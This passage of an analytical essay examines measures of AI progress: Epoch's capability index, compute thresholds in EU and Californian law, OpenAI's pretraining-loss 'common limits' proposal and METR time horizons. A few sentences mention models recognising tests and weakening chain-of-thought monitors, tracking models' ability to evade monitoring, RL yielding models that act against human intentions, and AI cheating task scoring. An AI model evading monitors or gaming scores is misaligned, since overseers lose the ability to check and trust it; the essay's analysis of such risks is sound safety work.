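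The public index showed no second break that summer, but it has risen faster since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend, extended from June, gave 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The new score is about five months ahead of that trend and at the top of the interval. Bogaart and colleagues call it one data point, which seems right, though the previous record was also on the high side.

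The cause of these breaks is still disputed. Epoch AI credits reasoning models for the 2024 break, but cannot separate the effects of RL, longer reasoning and greater inference compute, which all arrived within a few months of each other. Ho and colleagues' best estimate also puts the break several months before o1 appeared, although an estimate based on so few models could easily be off by that much. AI's help with research is an unlikely cause, because progress sped up well before AI could do much of a researcher's programming.

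If RL caused the faster pace, that pace might be temporary, because Ord's argument about costs implies that developers can't keep multiplying their RL compute cheaply. The scores of November 2026 don't show a slowdown yet. Anthropic credited human research for the jump with Mythos but gave no details. A larger model would also explain such a jump without any lasting change in pace.

Gregory Lewis, who wrote a long critique of AI capability measures under contract to Forethought, suspects that part of the 2024 break came from the benchmarks. Many new ones appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Their slopes in the ECI are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so the index may have begun to favour the strengths of the newest models just as they arrived. Lewis considers the evidence for this far from conclusive.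 WeirdML fits his account because it is a single test that did not change in 2024, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well.

### Does "twice as fast" mean anything?

The answer matters to at least one company's safety policy. Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if overall capabilities are progressing, or about to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a November 2026 filing for investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, thinks it already has.

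Cotra relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Even full disclosure would not be enough if Lewis is right that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals.

A claim about the speed of AI progress needs a scale with equal intervals, like temperature. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to say that one room is warming twice as fast as another. Exam marks usually only rank students. A student with six marks out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one with four, but the marks don't show that the first is 50% better. Lewis argues that existing measures of AI progress are more like exam marks.

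Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the researchers' assumption of a logistic curve. If every ECI point below about 135 counted as 2.3 points instead, all models would keep their rank, but most of the change in slope in 2024 would disappear. This alternative scale is ruled out only by the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same logistic curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. Real benchmarks follow that curve only roughly, and the data are too sparse to distinguish it from similar curves.

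Lewis doesn't think swapping one standard curve for another would change the general picture much, since a model's ECI already correlates almost perfectly with its plain rank. The problem is letting each benchmark have its own curve, because then only the ranking is left. Refitting the index with several other curves would at least show how much of the speed-up depends on the choice of curve.

Defenders of the ECI usually point out that it agrees with other measures. Ho and colleagues used some of the models to fit a straight line between ability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon (how long a task a model can complete), then tested the line on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. An index that was only an artefact of its formula would be unlikely to predict time horizons this well.

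The correlation is good evidence that the index measures something real, but it doesn't fix the size of the steps, because the index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are five points apart, a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Their time horizons were 293 and 719 minutes, so measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The correlation is equally compatible with both scales, although Lewis finds the result in minutes absurd and most people would agree.

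The measures are also less independent than they look. The three that show progress speeding up all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL works best. Pretraining loss has more natural units, but Kaplan notes that it does not depend on RL, so it can't settle the question either.

Lewis's objection is weaker against a sudden break than against a gradual one. Let g be any smooth, increasing function that turns ECI scores into some truer measure of ability. Progress on the new scale is then

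g′(C) × dC/dt

where g′(C) is the amount of true ability that one more ECI point is worth at score C. If the trend doubles its speed overnight, C is the same just before and just after, so g′(C) cancels and progress has doubled on the new scale too. A sharp break therefore means the same on every smooth scale. It could still mislead if the scale itself bends at that point, and this is why Lewis's suspicion about the benchmarks of 2024 is more damaging than his general point about intervals.

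When two rates of progress are measured years and dozens of points apart, the units of the index don't cancel out in their ratio. The ratio depends on how much ability a point at 170 represents compared with a point at 140, which nobody knows. Anthropic's threshold requires such a comparison, between progress now and progress before AI contributed much to research, and so does any claim that AI is gradually speeding up its own development. A company can make such a threshold definite by fixing the index, the benchmarks and the baseline rate in advance. The result would be partly a convention, but outsiders could at least check it.

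## Can training compute or pretraining loss replace tests of ability?

If ability follows from scale, developers might be able to estimate a model's ability from what went into it, without testing it. Lawmakers in Europe and California already do something similar by using training compute to identify the most advanced models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing shared safety limits partly on pretraining loss instead. Loss is available before anyone has given the model a task, though it is not strictly an input, since a developer has to train the model to measure it.

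### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer may argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission may add models below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026.

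California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Biden had used the same threshold in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Californian law requires anyone who has trained a model above the threshold to publish a report with each new model above it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts compute used for fine-tuning and RL as well as pretraining.

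Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, so legal duties can start before the model exists. Outsiders can roughly check the figure, because large training runs need a lot of chips. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler recommended compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger.

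Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. She noted that Llama 3 8B outperformed the older Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The difference in training compute was smaller, about fivefold, because Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Still, a fivefold reduction within a year is a serious problem for a threshold that lawmakers take years to revise.

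Published estimates of algorithmic progress show how quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Suppose an ability required exactly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2023. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same ability needs about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by 2026, and if it improves sixfold, about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more ordinary models over the threshold. Regulators can ignore old abilities once they are common if the law is meant to watch the leading models, but not if it is meant to control one dangerous ability, such as expert help with making a pathogen.

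Anthropic's disclosure about its compute poses a problem even for a regulator who wants to monitor only the leaders. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Anthropic counted operations as California's law does, then most of them are not frontier models under that law, even though some advanced the frontier. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained even one model above that threshold, but the requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it.

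Caputo (2025) made a related objection in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, before most of these rules applied. He wrote that AI laws around the world largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as evidence was growing that pretraining might be hitting a wall and companies were turning to reasoning at inference time. Pretraining hadn't hit a wall, and has since improved a great deal, but he was right about the gap in the laws. RL added so little to the training compute of the first reasoning models that it would hardly have moved them towards either threshold, and compute used at inference doesn't count at all.

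Small developers can also train better models than a compute threshold suggests. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the startup matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The training took 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about half as much as GPT-3, and cost about $500,000. With ten times as much compute, which is still only about a seventh of the EU threshold, Magic's model predicted text better than every publicly available base model. A compute threshold would therefore miss a model that a loss threshold would count as advanced.

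### OpenAI's loss curve

The proposal to use loss came from Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data, even though they look like separate techniques for separate abilities.

Prediction and compression are the same task because a program that assigns the next token probability p can store it in about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. A better predictor therefore produces a smaller file.

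Companies also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−L</sup> for the correct token.

Computer code is more predictable than conversation, and OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which no model has seen in training. Members of the GPT-4.5 team had already called the internal codebase their best held-out test, in a discussion that *GPT 4.5* quotes, and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.) overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's article, which correspond to these probabilities and file sizes:

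| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the next token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | about 1 |

Most tokens in a program are easy to guess, and every model gets them right, so the improvement from 37% to 47% has to come from the minority that depend on understanding what the code is for. This is why a change that sounds modest can separate GPT-3.5 from a model that does groundbreaking mathematics.

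Loss has some advantages over benchmarks as a measure of progress, because nobody has to grade answers and the score will not reach its limit soon. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Some experimental evidence also supports Pachocki's view that ability follows from loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with the same loss did equally well on other tasks, even if they differed in size and in the amount of text they were trained on. On some of those tasks, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain level. But all the models compared had the same architecture, tokenizer and source of text, and none of the leading companies' models meet those conditions.

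Even if a given loss always brought the same abilities, someone would still have to find out which ones. Pachocki does not know what abilities will appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, and says that developers may not be testing for them today. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says more bluntly that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. There is no reason to think anything special happens at a loss of 0.69, even though it is also the loss from guessing a fair coin toss. Davidson's forecast was so hard to check because nobody knew which tasks a given amount of compute would let AI do, and nobody knows this for a given loss either.

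### Why did loss fall so fast in 2026?

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models since GPT-3.5, leaving out one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would need almost three years to reduce loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

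The evidence for the break is stronger than the evidence for the number seven. METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier line is also unusually flat. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is more than the fitted line shows for the next three years combined. So "seven times faster" compares 2026 with a period in which OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from RL and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 the main exception.

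AI-assisted research is the explanation that would matter most, because it would mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But the timing makes it unlikely to have started the break. Loss started to fall with GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released in February 2026, so most of the research behind that model must date from 2025, when AI systems were much weaker researchers. AI may well have contributed more to the later models. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think that burst came in 2026.

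In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the delayed work all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about five or six months after Spud, which was enough time for another large training run, since outsiders think one takes three to four months. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than it had used for its earlier models. If this explanation is right, human researchers made most of the improvements, and the steep fall will end when the backlog runs out.

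Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, fits this explanation fairly well. According to METR, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. A company without a backlog should show a milder change. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain any speedup at Anthropic, and 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than the models before it. Something more general may also be happening, but loss curves from two companies are not enough to identify it.

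Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The test sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and consists entirely of code, which developers have increasingly emphasised in training. A model could become much better at predicting code without becoming better at much else. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models, and the three measures agreed closely. OpenAI's models may differ, but a measurement artefact now looks like the least likely of the three explanations for the break as a whole.

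A smaller worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. That would make the early trend look too flat by hiding some of the progress made in 2024, but it could not have produced a fall in 2026.

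### The same loss, very different ability

In early 2026, METR's own benchmark index and Epoch AI's ECI stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss fell below its trend. This is a problem for using loss in place of ability tests. If ability were a smooth function of loss alone, a sevenfold jump in how fast loss falls would produce a sevenfold jump in how fast ability rises, for the same reason that a sharp break in the ECI is the same proportional change in speed on every smooth scale. Capability indices are noisy, but not noisy enough to hide a jump that large. Either they miss most of what improved in 2026, or ability depends on much more than loss.

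OpenAI's earlier models show that ability does depend on more than loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used in his reply to Pachocki, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The typical probabilities that GPT-4o and o3 gave the next token differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Yet o3 scored 22 points higher, well over a year's progress at the pace of the time. Epoch AI gives o3 a similar score, 147, so the gap isn't due to Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. The models differed in their training after pretraining, mainly RL, and in the long reasoning that RL made useful. Pachocki himself notes that reasoning doesn't lower the loss.

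Loss even ranks some of these models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to train models to a loss below 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Pachocki's supporters could answer that loss measures a model's potential, which RL then turns into ability. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments support this, because models with lower pretraining loss almost always performed better at a given RL budget. One would expect the same result if RL mostly strengthens abilities that models gained in pretraining. But potential is a poor basis for a safety limit unless developers turn it into ability at a steady rate, and between GPT-4o and o3 they did a great deal of this in under a year.

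Ivanov estimated that rate for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He predicted each model's ECI from its loss before RL and its release date, which together explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%, so about half of the progress would have continued if pretraining had not improved.

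METR researchers offered a similar hypothesis on December 5, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Improving either raises benchmark scores, because the ECI and METR's index let a model write as much as it needs. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models became much better at using extra tokens while their loss hardly moved. If gains from extra tokens slowed in 2026 just as gains from pretraining picked up, benchmark scores could have kept rising at the same pace throughout.

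This would explain both the missing break and the gap between GPT-4o and o3, but it requires a convenient coincidence, with one source of progress slowing by about as much as the other sped up. If the hypothesis is right, tests that allow only a short answer or no visible reasoning should show OpenAI's models improving faster in early 2026. The indices may also lag, since developers need time to get the benefit of a new base model through RL, and the newest models score at or near the top of the range that Epoch AI's trend predicted.

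### Could developers agree on a limit?

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He expects those monitors and other current safety checks to get worse as loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

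Developers can forecast pretraining loss before a training run and track it during the run, so they could stop before reaching a loss limit. A test of the finished model can detect a dangerous ability only after the model exists. A loss limit also accounts for gains in pretraining efficiency, which let developers train more capable models without exceeding a limit on compute.

The difficulty begins with the unit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that loss per token depends on the size of the tokens, and that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more of them than OpenAI's does. Suppose a file is 1,000 tokens long and a model's loss on it is 0.91, for a total of 910. If another tokenizer cuts the same file into 1,200 tokens and the total stays the same, the loss is

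910 / 1,200 = 0.76

If a different tokenizer split the same file into a fifth more tokens, GPT-4's loss per token would match that of the model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics, even though GPT-4 would be no better at predicting the file. Without a correction, Anthropic's models would look much closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy, and they are right, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes most of the problem. Developers would still need a shared test sample, because each company currently measures its models on its own code. Kaplan says outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves, not their heights.

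Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he had three objections to basing a limit on loss. His main one was that loss doesn't capture the effects of RL, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 illustrates. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes the other two. A developer could change its training methods so that the loss gets worse but the model doesn't, and easily evade the limit. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be as capable as any other model. A regulator would notice a missing letter, but subtler tricks would be harder to spot. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial.

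Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards RL, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The worry is fair, though it comes from a company whose recent gains owe a lot to RL. A shift to RL also casts doubt on Ivanov's estimate that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would move researchers and chips from pretraining to RL, and ability at a fixed loss might then rise faster than it has so far, or more slowly if RL gives diminishing returns on an unchanged base model. Ivanov does not know whether his result would hold after such a shift.

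A cap on finished models would also leave research unrestricted. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects that companies would keep finding better algorithms under the cap, and that progress would jump when the cap was lifted or someone broke it. He prefers caps on compute or mandatory delays before deployment. Compute caps slow experiments as well as large training runs, so they address this problem better, but they have the gaps that Hooker described.

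Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for most of these criticisms, and OpenAI employees said that he was not making a specific proposal. Kaplan's counterproposal names three measurements to track alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He says that Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others. He treats loss as one warning among several, a smaller role than Pachocki gives it. The other three measurements require testing the finished model or studying the people who work with it, which tracking loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

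## Can AI ability be measured by how long a task takes people?

METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. This measure, called the time horizon, is easier to understand than an ECI score of 150, which means little to anyone who hasn't studied the index, because everybody knows what an hour's work is. METR's chart of time horizons is one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress.

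### How METR works out a time horizon

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, started with 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
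| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a financial testing program, ideally 30-fold, by writing code for a graphics chip |

METR pays people to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For the first set of tasks, people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

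METR then runs the AI on the tasks, now six times on each. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs in case the AI cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the ECI uses, to the AI's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)<sup>s</sup>)

Here p is the AI's chance of success at a task that takes people t minutes. H is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals H, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula can be written as a straight line in the logarithm of human time:

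ln(p/(1−p)) = s(ln H − ln t)

Suppose an AI succeeds at 90% of tasks that take people 5 minutes and 30% of tasks that take them 3 hours. The left side is 2.20 for the short tasks and −0.85 for the long ones. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

3.04 = s × ln(180/5) = 3.58s, so s = 0.85

and putting that back into the equation for the short tasks gives

ln H = ln 5 + 2.20/0.85 = 4.20, so H is about 66 minutes.

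The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the chance of success is 80%:

| Time for a skilled person | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 90% |
| 13 minutes | 80% |
| 66 minutes | 50% |
| 3 hours | 30% |
| 8 hours | 16% |

This AI's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found in real models. Anyone who wants to give an AI work without checking the results would care more about the 99% horizon, but METR doesn't report one. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

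A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. An AI's chance of success also varies widely among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time at another third. Task length therefore predicts how an AI does on a large group of tasks much better than how it does on any single one.

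### From one hour to twelve

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. If the seven-month trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

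A trend like this can still give a useful forecast when all the measured horizons are off by the same large factor. If every horizon were ten times too long, the predicted milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years. An error in the doubling time matters more because it compounds.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 of the models again (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. GPT-4 now looked weaker than before and GPT-5 stronger, probably because the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its earlier results for the oldest models.

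| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, after publishing the first four rows, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its later figure for Opus 4.5 is 293 minutes, or slightly under five hours.

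The result for Opus 4.6 surprised even people who follow these measurements professionally. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came out just two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a measured horizon of 12 hours, half the forecast. In March, Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too conservative, though without taking the 12-hour figure literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

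### Running out of long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than a day's work to more than a week's. Its upper end is 12 times its lower end, a gap of more than three and a half doublings. Even at METR's January estimate of the pace since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, horizons would take over ten months to grow that much. METR cannot narrow the interval much by running the model more often. When an AI succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time falls among the few longest tasks, so the estimate depends on a handful of results.

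Those few tasks also have the least reliable lengths. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

More long tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Suppose METR wanted 100 tasks that each take a 40-hour week, with three successful attempts at each, and paid $100 an hour. The successful attempts alone would cost

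100 × 3 × 40 × $100 = $1.2 million.

In HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks in the 2025 study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. At the same success rate, and if failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, the bill would be about $2.3 million. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a set of tasks that took half a year to prepare would also be more than one and a half doublings behind by the time it was ready.

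METR's work on unreleased models shows how an evaluator can assess a model when the available tasks are not hard enough to reveal its limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to put a quick upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because, in a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise.

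By September, METR (2026) was relying mainly on what Anthropic told it about Claude Mythos 5.1, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its own tests as a supplement. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mostly on one machine-learning speed contest and more information from Anthropic. These judgements may well be right, but they lack the time horizon's main attraction, which is that an outsider measured it.

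### Whose hours, and at what work?

Critics also doubt that time horizons measured on METR's tasks apply to ordinary work. Unlike most jobs, the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But success on the messier half had improved at a similar rate to success on the less messy half, with no sign of a plateau. METR later found that AI performance drops substantially when people, instead of a program, judge the whole result.

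This reply is reasonable for the trend in time horizons but weak for their absolute length. Even METR's messier tasks could be scored by a program, so they provide little evidence about work with no checkable answer. Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's contractors are new to each task, whereas an employee knows the code and how it has broken before. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of a maintainer's time. METR acknowledges this and advises people to read a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. That definition is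 sensible, but it makes the horizon a poor guide to how much of an experienced employee's day an AI could take over.

Another bias makes horizons too short instead, because METR averages only the successful attempts. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR counts it as a two-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. When it also varied the human times within plausible limits, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

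ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, those people would have finished sooner than a typical professional, so the hardest tasks would look shorter than they should, and AI time horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. Of the objections about the choice of people, only this one could change the trend in horizons as well as their level.

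Another statistical problem is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The relationship was close to linear except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty was nearly flat. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, but much more to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, which may account for some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. It can't explain the rapid growth since then, because every leading model has been well past 30 minutes.

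The complaint that METR tests only software has the best answer of the three. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine other benchmarks, covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The data were rougher than in the original study, but horizons grew at broadly similar rates. The horizons themselves differed greatly in length, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. So an AI system has a time horizon only for a particular set of tasks.

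### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by adding more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI research needs are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

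The two figures fit the earlier results. From 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in a little over six months and grow tenfold in a year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the old seven-month pace. If the faster pace continued, AI would reach the month-long tasks of the 2025 forecast around the middle of 2027, at least a year before the forecast's earliest date. Extrapolating requires more caution than it did in 2025, because the lengths of the new tasks are estimates and the latest points on the chart depend most on those tasks.

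Kinniment and colleagues also use METR's own capability index, the MCI. An index like the ECI can keep ranking models without anyone timing people on week-long tasks, but its scores are not in units that people understand.

The update's most informative part may be the tasks that have no horizon at all. METR wanted to test judgement, which AI research needs and which RL is hard to apply to, because nobody can quickly check whether a decision was good. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. (In September, METR (2026) had already tested Claude Opus 5.5 on LMCA, a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings.)

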